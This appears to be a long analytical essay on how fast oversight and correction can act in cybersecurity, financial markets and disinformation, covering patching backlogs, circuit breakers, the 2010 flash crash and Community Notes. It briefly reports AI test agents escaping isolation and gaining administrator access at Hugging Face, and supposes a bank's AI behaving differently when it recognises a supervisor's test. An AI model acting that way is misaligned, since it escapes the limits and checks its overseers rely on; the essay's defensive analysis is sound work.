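Suppose detection and reaction together take 50 minutes, and each barrier delays an intruder for 29. The company then needs two barriers, which give it 58 minutes. If AI helps attackers get through each barrier in half the time, the company needs four. If automatic isolation cuts detection and reaction to a total of 6 minutes, one barrier is enough in either case.

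The delays from successive barriers add up only if each barrier requires a different credential. According to noze, a single stolen credential at Hugging Face gave the agents administrator access to several groups of servers, because someone had given an account too many rights. The separation between those groups therefore didn't slow an intruder who had that credential.

Marius Horatau, a security engineer, sees OpenAI's part of the incident in the same way. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), he argues that OpenAI isolated its agents from each other but gave them all access to one shared service with a network connection. Web browser designers have long assumed that attackers will eventually break out of this kind of isolation, so they add further barriers behind it. On this view, OpenAI needed better isolation more than faster detection.

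This is mostly right about the cause, and OpenAI's remedies support it. The company now puts high-risk tests behind two independent layers of network controls and denies them internet access. But the agents found several previously unknown flaws within weeks, so speed matters too. Any design has flaws, and the faster attackers can search for them, the less time defenders have before someone exploits the next one.

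Decoys can slow attackers down and help defenders detect them sooner. SANS recommends planting fake passwords, accounts and servers, because AI agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. Employees have little reason to use a fake password, so an alert about its use is rarely false. Such alerts are therefore a good trigger for automatic containment, while most ordinary alerts are too unreliable for this.

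Segmentation also blocks staff from access they sometimes need, so someone has to approve exceptions. Each exception weakens the separation, and after a few years the company may have as little of it as it started with.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI has changed repair more than any other step, because it finds flaws much faster than before. The organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 used it to look for flaws in their own software, as part of Project Glasswing. Anthropic said that by late May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

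Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Its figures for late May show where a backlog formed.

| Stage | Flaws the model rated serious |
|---|---|
| Found by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
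| Fixed | 75 |

These numbers come from the company that sells the model, but outside security firms did most of the checking. About 9% of the checked findings were false, so maintainers cannot simply accept every finding. Experts had looked at only 28% of the list. Maintainers had fixed 14% of the flaws they knew about, though many of the reports were recent.

Fixes took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. This is the same problem as having too many actions to review. A better tool for finding vulnerabilities makes the queue longer unless someone also pays people to check and fix what it finds.

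In April, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla is well staffed, with paid security engineers, and it has automated tests and a way to send updates directly to its users. A volunteer who maintains software alongside a day job gets reports from the same model but has none of these resources.

Writing a patch may soon be the easy part of fixing a software flaw. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. DARPA designed the test so that a program could check the results, but maintainers of real software also have to make sure that a patch does not break something their users depend on.

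### Getting the fix installed

A flaw remains open on every computer that has not installed the patch. In a 2025 report, the telecoms company Verizon examined flaws in edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access servers, which connect a network to the internet. Organisations had fully repaired only 54% of these flaws within the year, and the median repair took 32 days. CrowdStrike reports that 40% of the flaws that China-linked hackers exploited in 2025 were in edge devices.

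Governments can set deadlines for fixing security flaws. Since 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has kept a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Civilian federal agencies normally have two weeks to fix a recent flaw on this list, but CISA can set a shorter deadline. In July 2025, it gave them one day to fix a flaw in a widely used remote-access product from Citrix. In May 2026, Reuters reported that officials were considering making three days the norm because of AI-assisted hacking.

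A shorter patching deadline helps only against attacks that begin after the deadline. In the invented example of ten flaws above, a two-week deadline already gets six of them patched a day before they are attacked. A three-day deadline would widen that margin but would not help with the other four, which attackers exploit before a patch exists. Only barriers and detection protect against flaws of this kind, and CrowdStrike counted 42% more of them in 2025 than in 2024.

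Testing is one reason patches are delayed, because a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, one from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A company can still patch its office computers within one working day by updating 1% of them, waiting four hours, continuing with 10%, waiting another four hours and then updating the rest. A hospital or power station may need to wait until it can safely switch a machine off.

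Old equipment limits defenders more, because its maker may no longer produce patches. In February 2026 CISA told federal agencies to remove unsupported edge devices from their networks, and gave them 12 to 18 months for most of the work. Buying and installing a replacement takes months, even if the agency detects an attack quickly. Until the new device is in place, the agency can only separate the old one from the rest of the network.

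People often blame old equipment for delays that have other causes. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service. The UK's National Audit Office found that most infected computers ran Windows 7, not the outdated Windows XP that many commentators blamed. Microsoft still supported Windows 7 and had released a patch for it 59 days before the attack, but the trusts had not installed it. The Audit Office added that better firewall management would have protected even the unpatched computers.

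People limit how fast most computers can be fixed, because they have to check findings, install patches and answer for the result if something breaks. Testing adds hours or days, or longer if a machine cannot easily be shut down. Old equipment is the limit for a minority of systems, but these are often exposed to the internet or used to run a hospital.

### Which steps need machine speed

The case for automation is strongest for containment, which has to happen within minutes, but it also depends on what the program switches off. As with emergency powers, automatic isolation is worthwhile if the chance that an alert is real exceeds the cost of isolation divided by the harm it prevents. Suppose a successful intrusion would cost a company 5 million. Disconnecting one server for an hour costs 500, so it is worthwhile if more than one alert in 10,000 is real. Shutting down the whole platform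 costs 1 million, so more than one in five must be real.

A program should therefore isolate individual machines and cancel individual passwords without human approval. A person should normally decide on a complete shutdown, but if the danger is grave enough, the shutdown should happen anyway after a time limit. For a test like OpenAI's, stopping loses little more than computing time, so that limit can be very short.

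Triage needs machines mainly because no team could read the thousands of weak signs that machines can combine. But someone has to be awake to receive the result and have clear authority to act on it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had no rule that made stopping the default, and a faster alert would not have fixed that.

Repairing flaws takes people, time and money. Even if all 6,202 serious flaws that Mythos Preview reported in open-source software had come with a finished patch, maintainers would still have had to check the patches, and users would still have had to install them. Money for maintainers and for replacing old devices would probably prevent more attacks than another tool that finds flaws. Until vulnerable systems are patched or replaced, barriers inside the network are their best protection.

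## Financial markets: automatic brakes and supervisors' judgment

Stock markets have relied on automatic containment for decades. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6%, and a year later the exchanges introduced circuit breakers, rules fixed in advance that halt trading when prices fall too far. These rules apply whatever the cause of the fall, so their record helps show whether a simple brake can substitute for fast judgment.

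### The flash crash

At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program with a target of selling an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

This rule was flawed because resales also counted toward the volume. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, and the added volume made the program sell more.

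Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute and fast traders resell each of the program's contracts h times. The program's sales per minute then settle at

S = 0.09 × 10,000 / (1 − 0.09 × (1 + h))

Without resales, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. With five resales per contract, it sells about 1,960, and with eleven, its sales keep growing every minute.

In the real market, high-frequency traders resold contracts very often. According to the US regulators' joint report, they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds shortly before the low point, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.

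By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and buyers' orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% in the next 23 minutes.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last buy orders at each price before slower traders could. It favours short trading pauses, which stop traders from racing each other and give buyers time to place orders.

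The timing suggests that the pause helped, although with only one case we can't rule out that prices were about to recover anyway. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the original seller's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery didn't happen because it stopped. The pause worked before anyone understood the problem. But FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports an advisory committee's warning that five seconds might be too short after major news.

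The pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but the 60% cut-off was chosen after the event, and an investor who had sold at a 55% discount was left with the loss.

The market-wide circuit breaker never tripped, because it required a 10% fall and the Dow fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because the rules at the time allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 pm (MWCB Working Group, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group*, 2021).

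### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of an error in its software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what happened.

Knight was updating the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and never tested the function again. When trading opened, the server kept sending orders and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

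Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name. The emails were not formal alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior employees saw a large position building in one account, but the monitoring tool did not display the account's limit and fell behind when volume was high.

The staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well. Knight stayed connected to the market because its technicians had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect.

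The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. By the end Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, which had grown by an average of $2.5 million a second. An automatic stop at $2 million would have acted in under a second. The account also held positions from other sources, so that limit might have blocked legitimate trades. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. At the same ratio of losses to positions, Knight would then have lost about $7 million.

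A simple program without AI could have prevented this loss. By comparing the number of orders coming in with the number going out, it would have detected the error almost immediately. The SEC already required brokers to have automatic checks of this kind, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate about them five months earlier, believing that the company complied.

### The brakes now in use

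US markets now combine several automatic controls.

| Control | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Check before each order | An order looks mistaken or duplicated, or exceeds a credit or capital limit | The broker's software rejects the order |
| Price band | For most large shares, a price 5% away from the average of the past five minutes | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds |
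| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | A 15-minute halt at 7% and 13% (only before 3:25 pm), and no more trading that day at 20% |
| Kill switch | A person's decision or a limit set in advance | The firm's open orders disappear and it cannot send new ones |

Checks before each order are the best protection against an error like Knight's. Price bands would have missed much of it, because the SEC linked Knight's trading to price moves of more than 5% in only 75 of the 154 shares affected. A kill switch would have worked only if someone had been willing to press it. Since 2018, EU rules have required algorithmic trading firms to have one.

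Price bands fill the main gap in the safeguards of 2010, when the pause in E-mini trading did nothing for individual shares. They also apply to each share separately, so a mistake in one does not stop trading in the rest.

### The four halts of March 2020

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the S&P 500 fell far enough to halt all US share trading on four days.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
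|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts worked well mechanically. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But staff at the CME learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading in the affected futures by hand, about a minute late. Traders exchanged around 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

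It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed the market. The MWCB Working Group concludes that they did, because prices were less volatile after trading resumed. Its summary says that volatility returned to about its January level, before the turmoil, but its detailed analysis shows this only for exchange-traded funds. Volatility in other shares settled at about the level of the other turbulent days that spring.

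This comparison also has a basic weakness, because a halt begins when the market is at its most extreme, and extremes usually fade whether or not anyone intervenes. The group consisted of exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, with advisers from trading firms, so it was partly judging its members' own system. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, similarly reports that selling pressure eased after the halts.

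*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a better method, comparing how trading changed with and without a halt. Volatility and trading costs rose just after the market reopened, but more investors bought the shares that had fallen most. This suggests the halts helped buyers return but did not immediately calm trading.

Prices fell further after every halt, but investors had good reasons to think that companies were worth less, so the falls don't show that the circuit breaker failed. A halt can give investors time to read the news, but it can't prevent a fall in prices that the news justifies. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, asked in an MIT Sloan article whether it was necessary to halt trading so often during such a shock.

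A halt is more clearly useful against errors. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found in a computer simulation that circuit breakers and price limits are about equally effective if they use the same price range and time window. The paper favours a circuit breaker only when a single share falls because of mistaken orders. For a whole index, according to the paper, the prospect of a halt can itself cause a sharp fall.

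### China's circuit breaker

The best-known example of this danger is China's circuit breaker, which took effect on 1 January 2016. It halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies moved 5% from its previous close, and for the rest of the day if the index moved 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 pm. Trading stopped for 15 minutes, resumed, and then ended for the day at 1:33. On 7 January the market was open for only 14 minutes in total, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

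Economists call the likely cause the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to attract the price. An investor who wants to sell soon can wait for a better price or sell at once. Waiting is risky if a halt may come first. It makes sense to sell at once if

q × L > c

where q is the chance of a halt before the investor would otherwise sell, L is the expected loss from being unable to sell, and c is the cost of selling in a hurry. In an invented example, L is 5% of the shares' value and c is 0.5%, so the investor sells if the chance of a halt exceeds 10%.

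1. The index is down 3% and the chance of a halt is 5%. Most investors wait, but a few who urgently need cash sell.
2. Their sales push the index down to 4%. The chance of a halt is now 15%, so ordinary investors sell too.
3. The index reaches 5% and trading stops. During the halt, everyone can see that a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day.
4. When trading resumes, the chance of a second halt is perhaps 50%. Almost everyone who was thinking of selling does so immediately, and the market closes within minutes.

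Investors who fear a trading halt each act sensibly, but their combined actions cause it. Buyers have less reason to hurry, since they may get a lower price later.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive a similar result from a formal model in which volatility rises steeply as the market approaches the threshold. They also find support for it in market data.

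Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, examined second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached a circuit-breaker threshold, while the overall downward trend and ordinary volatility did not change. More traders wanted to trade immediately, but the supply of orders they could trade against stayed about the same. The researchers found no such link to the thresholds during an earlier large fall, before China had a circuit breaker. This comparison strengthens their case, but the circuit breaker existed for only four trading days.

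Investors had another reason to sell besides the circuit breaker: a ban on sales by major shareholders was about to expire. Some analysts expected those shareholders to sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017). Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that a spokesman for the regulator denied that the circuit breaker was the main cause of the slump but admitted that it had done more harm than good. Kim, Suardi and Zhao agree in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

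China's regulators could have learned from an American mistake. The first US thresholds, set in 1988, were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, or about 12% and 19%. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points in 1997, but share prices had risen so much that the first halt, on 27 October that year, came after a fall of only 4.5%. A second halt came 24 minutes after trading resumed and closed the market for the day. The SEC's staff concluded that the thresholds were far too low. Observers also thought the small gap between them might have encouraged selling, and China's thresholds were even closer together.

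The evidence for a magnet effect in the United States in 2020 is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observes that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the 7% threshold. The MWCB Working Group rejects the idea, partly because the S&P 500 kept falling after each halt and then stopped short of 13%. But that is weak evidence on whether investors rushed to sell before the 7% halt. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so only the fall on 18 March was slow enough to be a good test. The wider gap between thresholds probably helped limit any magnet effect, since after one halt investors were still far from the next.

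### How AI systems could run together

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to cause faster and larger runs than those of 2010 or 2016. Banks normally try to maximise profit, but in a crisis they try to survive. Danielsson argues in *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* that the first bank to act is the most likely to survive. It can withdraw its money from other banks or sell its assets while prices are still high, while the last to act may go bankrupt.

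An AI system can watch the market for signs that others are about to act. If one bank's system sells, the others may treat this as evidence of trouble and sell too, even without communicating or breaking any law. Many banks also buy their AI from the same few suppliers, train it on similar data and update it at similar times, so their systems may reach the same conclusion almost simultaneously.

Similarity between banks' AIs is dangerous because an AI can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a bank's AI puts the chance of a crisis at 5%, and then another bank withdraws its money from the market. If banks withdraw in 80% of crises but only 10% of normal times, the AI should raise its estimate to about 30%. If a second bank withdraws and the AI treats this as independent evidence, its estimate rises to 77%. But if the two other banks use the same model and the same data, the second withdrawal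 adds almost no information, and the right estimate is still about 30%. An AI that doesn't know this will overestimate the risk and withdraw its own bank's money too.

In their Systemic Risk Centre article, Danielsson and Uthemann predict that AI will smooth out small price movements on ordinary days but make extreme ones more likely. A market about to suffer a run could then look as calm as a safe one.

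No financial crisis has followed this pattern yet. The flash crash shows that programs can make a fall worse by reacting to each other, but those programs were simple and prices recovered within the hour. Regulators can halt trading, require firms to hold more cash or limit how many banks depend on one supplier, so Danielsson and Uthemann go too far when they write that the authorities can do nothing to prevent such behaviour.

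A bank run can already be extremely fast without AI. On Thursday 9 March 2023, customers withdrew about $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, or $70 million a minute if spread over ten hours. That was a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the next day. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual, a larger bank, took ten days to withdraw $16.7 billion before it failed.

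US regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday morning and announced on Sunday evening that all its customers would get their money back. The weekend gave them time to decide, much as a circuit breaker would. Regulators would not have those two days in an AI-driven run on a market that never closes.

But the supervisors' most damaging delay lasted much longer than a weekend. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, they were slow to recognise the bank's weaknesses and then did not press it hard enough to fix them. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed. A faster response in March would not have made up for these earlier failures.

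### Links between supervisors' and banks' AI

Danielsson and Uthemann propose linking supervisors directly to banks' AI. A supervisor could then query every bank's system about how it would respond to a given situation and combine the results.

Suppose ten banks each plan to sell $2 billion of a bond if its price falls by 5%. To each bank, its own plan looks cautious. But if every $1 billion of sales lowers the price by another 0.4%, their combined sales would lower it by a further 8%. Only someone who knows all ten plans can foresee this. The Bank of England ran an exercise of this kind with about 50 firms, but it took from June 2023 to November 2024. A direct link could make it possible to run such a test every day.

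The banks might not answer truthfully. A bank could connect a more cautious version of its AI, or the AI might recognise a test and behave differently. The supervisor can compare each answer with what the bank does when prices really fall, but this comparison works best for small, frequent shocks. If banks switch to prioritising survival on one day in a thousand, as Danielsson puts it, the supervisor can check the most important answer only about once every four years.

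The supervisor's questions can also reveal its concerns. If it suddenly asks ten times about the same bond, a bank's AI may infer that the bond is in trouble and sell it. The supervisor could hide its real questions among many random ones. It would also have to protect the link, because a hacker with access to it could see how every bank plans to behave in a crisis.

These links are still worth testing, because even imperfect answers could reveal that many banks plan to sell the same assets. But a supervisor should treat the answers as one source of evidence, because a bank's AI may not do what its answers predict.

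### Liquidity that releases itself

Danielsson and Uthemann's automatic crisis facilities could lend money to the market just as banks' AI systems are calculating whether to pull out. If the systems factor in that cash will be available, they have less reason to pull out. Deposit insurance works the same way, since customers who trust it do not need to queue outside the bank.

A modest version of the proposal already exists in the euro area. If a bank there still owes its central bank money at the end of the day, the debt automatically becomes an overnight loan, for which the bank must have provided collateral. The proposed facility would go further because it would have to detect a crisis.

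False alarms would be common. Suppose a real crisis begins on one trading day in a thousand, and the trigger detects nearly all of these but also fires on 1% of ordinary days. In a thousand days it would fire about 11 times, and only one of those alarms would signal a real crisis. A false headline, like the one about US tariffs in April 2025, could set it off.

How much this matters depends on what the facility does. An overnight loan against good collateral does little harm if it proves unnecessary, because the bank repays it the next day. Buying assets or guaranteeing a bank's debts is much harder to undo. A machine can safely take small, reversible steps such as making the loan or isolating a single computer, and leave larger decisions to people.

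A trader could also set off the facility on purpose. Suppose the central bank will buy a certain bond once its price has fallen 10%, and the price is down 9%. A trader who owns $5 billion of the bond could sell $100 million to push the price past the threshold. If the central bank's purchases then raise the price by 4%, the trader gains almost $200 million on the rest. Basing the trigger on the average price over an hour would make this harder, but the facility would then react more slowly in a real crisis.

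Banks have already exploited a fixed rule of this kind. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve offered banks loans under a new program at a rate tied to market expectations. In late 2023, this rate fell below the interest rate it paid on banks' deposits, so banks could borrow from the Federal Reserve, deposit the money there and keep the difference. Borrowing rose from about $110 billion in early November to almost $170 billion in January, when the Federal Reserve raised the loan rate. Bankers found this opportunity without autonomous AI, which might find similar opportunities sooner.

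Moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the losses, develops more slowly. A bank that holds $10 billion in cash might earn an extra 1%, or $100 million a year, by lending it out. If it can count on automatic loans in a crisis, it has less reason to keep the cash. The central bank can limit this by charging for access and lending only against collateral that the bank has provided in advance.

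Collateral was also a practical problem in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank could not move enough of it to the Federal Reserve in time. The bank had not tested its ability to borrow from the Fed in 2022. An automatic decision to lend would not have helped much unless the bank had prepared. Central banks could require that preparation now, without waiting for AI.

### What supervisors use today

Supervisors are far from running anything like this. At the UK's FCA, for example, most of the new AI tools are still being planned or tested.

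| FCA tool | Status |
|---|---|
| Scanning about 100,000 websites a day for possible scams | In use, according to a 2023 speech |
| AI to detect market manipulation | Tested with firms at an event in 2024 |
| Internal tool to speed up the authorisation of firms | In development |
| Generative AI to review documents | Part of the work programme for 2026/27 |
| AI agents as "first responder" in market surveillance | Under exploration in June 2026 |

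A-Team Insight, a trade publication, describes the website scans and the 2024 event. The scans lead to public warnings and tips for the police, so slower institutions still handle the results. Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation* reports that people will still make the regulatory decisions under the 2026/27 programme.

The plan for a "first responder" sounds closest to oversight at machine speed. Rathi said in June that the FCA was exploring AI agents to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets, where banks and large investors trade. The FCA receives a billion rows of data a day. A person reading one row a second would need almost 32 years to get through them, so the FCA needs programs to select what people look at.

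However, Rathi was talking about catching market abuse, such as insider trading, more quickly. He did not propose that the agents stop trades or lend money. If an agent wrongly suspects a trader, an investigator can drop the case before it does any harm, if there is time to review it properly. Another FCA speech, *Composing the future*, insists that technology cannot replace human judgment in overseeing markets.

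## Disinformation: how fast corrections arrive

Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive, while misinformation also covers honest mistakes. Either can do damage before anyone checks it. On 7 April 2025, a false headline added about $2.4 trillion to the value of US shares in ten minutes, and the White House took almost half an hour to deny it.

### The false tariff headline

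At about 8:30 that morning, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, whether the government would consider a 90-day pause in its new tariffs. Hassett answered that the president would decide. Czopek (2025) reconstructs what happened next in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied amid false headlines*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

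| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:09 | Share prices start to rise |
| 10:11 | An X account with about 700 followers posts that, according to Hassett, Trump is considering a pause for every country except China |
| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an account with 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, repeats the claim |
| 10:14 | ForexLive, a market news site, warns that the source is unclear |
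| Shortly after | The television channel CNBC repeats the claim, and Reuters publishes it, citing CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House denies it |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X denies it too |

The S&P 500 gained almost 6% between 10:08 and 10:18, according to The Journal. Roberts (2025), in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*, puts the gain at over 7% and reports that nearly all of it disappeared after the White House denied the report. The Dow went from a loss of 1,700 points to a gain of more than 800 and back to a loss of 629, according to the Associated Press's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets before White House denied it* (2025).

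Under the timing rule, the protection time was less than ten minutes, while detection and reaction took about 25. The market-wide trading halt could not have helped, because only market falls trigger it.

Deleting the posts on X would not have prevented the jump either, since prices were rising two minutes before the first one. Traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange were cheering by about 10:12, according to GBH's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025). The Walter Bloomberg account repeated the headline because traders were buying in response to it. The account's owner later told the Wall Street Journal that the market's movement had made the headline look credible.

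The fastest correction was ForexLive's warning, three minutes after the first post. A reporter had to reach the White House to show that the claim was false, but anyone could see that nobody had named a source. Labelling a claim "unconfirmed" is therefore much faster than labelling it "false", and also safer. On 9 April, Trump announced a 90-day pause for every country except China. The headline had still misreported Hassett, and PolitiFact kept its "False" rating, but a program that blocked all talk of a pause because the White House had denied it would have suppressed a correct prediction.

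Prices returned to roughly their earlier level, but investors who had bought at the top and sold after the denial did not recover their losses. Nobody has established where the headline came from. The correction worked quickly because one office could settle the question and every trader was waiting for its answer. These conditions rarely hold for false claims on social media.

### How Community Notes works

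Community Notes is X's system for correcting misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

To find such notes, X's software fits a model to all the ratings:

predicted rating = b + i + f × s

Here b is how generous the rater usually is, i is the note's general helpfulness, f is the rater's viewpoint and s is the note's slant. X displays the note if i reaches about 0.4.

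In an invented example, raters on the left have f = −1, those on the right have f = +1, and b is 0.3 for everyone. Ninety percent of raters on the left and 10% on the right find note A helpful. The model fits these ratings if i = 0.2 and s = −0.4, so X does not display the note. Eighty percent of raters on each side find note B helpful, which gives i = 0.5 and s = 0, so X displays it. If 90 of note A's 100 raters are on the left, 82 of the 100 find it helpful, and a simple majority vote would rank it above note B.

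Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the software also pulls i towards zero when a note has few ratings. In practice, a note needs at least ten ratings.

This makes it hard for one political side to control the notes, but most notes never appear. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) finds that 87.9% of notes on health never collect enough votes for a verdict. Agreement can also break down after a note appears. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2% of the notes X displayed between November 2022 and July 2024 later disappeared. Many first verdicts are therefore provisional, though a note that disappears isn't necessarily wrong.

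### How late the notes arrive

Three studies estimated how much notes reduce reposting, each with a different comparison. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts reduces the sharing of false news* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) compared posts whose notes scored just above the threshold for display with posts whose notes scored just below it. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compared each post that got a visible note with an average of posts that had spread in the same way but never got one. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) matched posts by their authors and content.

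| Study | Period | Median delay of the note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in all reposts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | Dec 2022 – Dec 2023 | 14 hours | 49% | 16% |
| Slaughter and colleagues | Mar – Jun 2023 | About 23 hours | 46% | 12% |
| Chuai and colleagues | Oct 2022 – Jun 2024 | 18 hours | 62% | 15% |

An earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023), found no significant effect. Renault and colleagues attribute this to its comparing only the final totals for posts with and without notes, not what happened before and after each note appeared. The three later studies agree, which is good evidence that notes reduce sharing and that most sharing happens before a note appears.

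A simple model shows why the delay matters so much. Suppose half of a post's views come in the first five hours, and half of the remaining views in every five hours after that. The share still to come after t hours is

2^(−t/5)

When a note appears after 15 hours, seven eighths of the views have already happened. If reposts follow the same pattern and a note halves those still to come, its effect on total reposts depends on the delay as follows.

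| Note appears after | Reposts still to come | Reposts prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 76% | 38% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 25% |
| 10 hours | 25% | 13% |
| 15 hours | 13% | 6% |

Real reposts tail off more slowly. Renault and colleagues found that half came within 5 hours but 20% came after 16 hours. Notes also appear sooner on popular posts, which helps explain why the measured reduction is larger than 6%. Views may accumulate even faster than reposts, since the 2023 study quotes an estimate that a post gets half its views within 80 minutes.

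Chuai and colleagues estimate that if every note had appeared two hours after the post, total reposts would have fallen by 53% instead of 15%. This is an extrapolation, because only 5% of the notes appeared within four hours. Slaughter and colleagues found the same pattern in real posts. Total reposts fell by 25% when the note came within 12 hours, and by 0.1% when it took more than 47 hours. In the slowest group, views grew 14% more than expected after the note, perhaps because it drew attention to an old post.

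The speed of a correction matters less for what people end up believing than for how far a false claim spreads. In a 2021 experiment by Nadia Brashier and colleagues, people judged headlines more accurately a week later if they had seen the correction after the headline than if they had seen it before or alongside. X notifies users when a post they liked or shared receives a note. A late note can therefore still correct some readers' beliefs, but it cannot undo their earlier shares.

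### AI note writers

Since September 2025, AI programs have been able to propose notes on X, choosing from lists of posts that users have questioned. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A program must first pass automated checks on 50 trial notes. Its daily limit then depends on its success with human raters. A program with a net success rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500.

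AI soon took over much of the writing. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X’s Community Notes*. In June a single system, the Community Writer, wrote 52%. Miller and colleagues, who report the June figure, belong to the Community Notes team at X that built the system, so the figure is the company's account of its own product. They also report that the number of notes displayed each day had risen by 86% by September 2026.

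Studies seem to conflict on how well raters receive AI notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* finds that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months, and X displayed 13% of its notes, compared with 18% of human notes on the same posts.

The two analyses differ mainly in which notes they compared. R Street's figures include every human note, many of them on posts that few raters saw. Li and Bakker looked only at posts their program had chosen, where human notes usually came first and collected about twice as many ratings as the AI notes. When they counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes higher on average, though by less at the political extremes.

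These figures measure approval, not accuracy. The best evidence on accuracy is an older study from 2024, cited by Miller and colleagues, which found that 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. R Street found that AI notes can be accurate but useless. For example, one program explained the origin of a cartoon character to people who were sharing a joke. Raters who marked AI notes "not helpful" gave as their reason, about half the time, that the post did not need a note.

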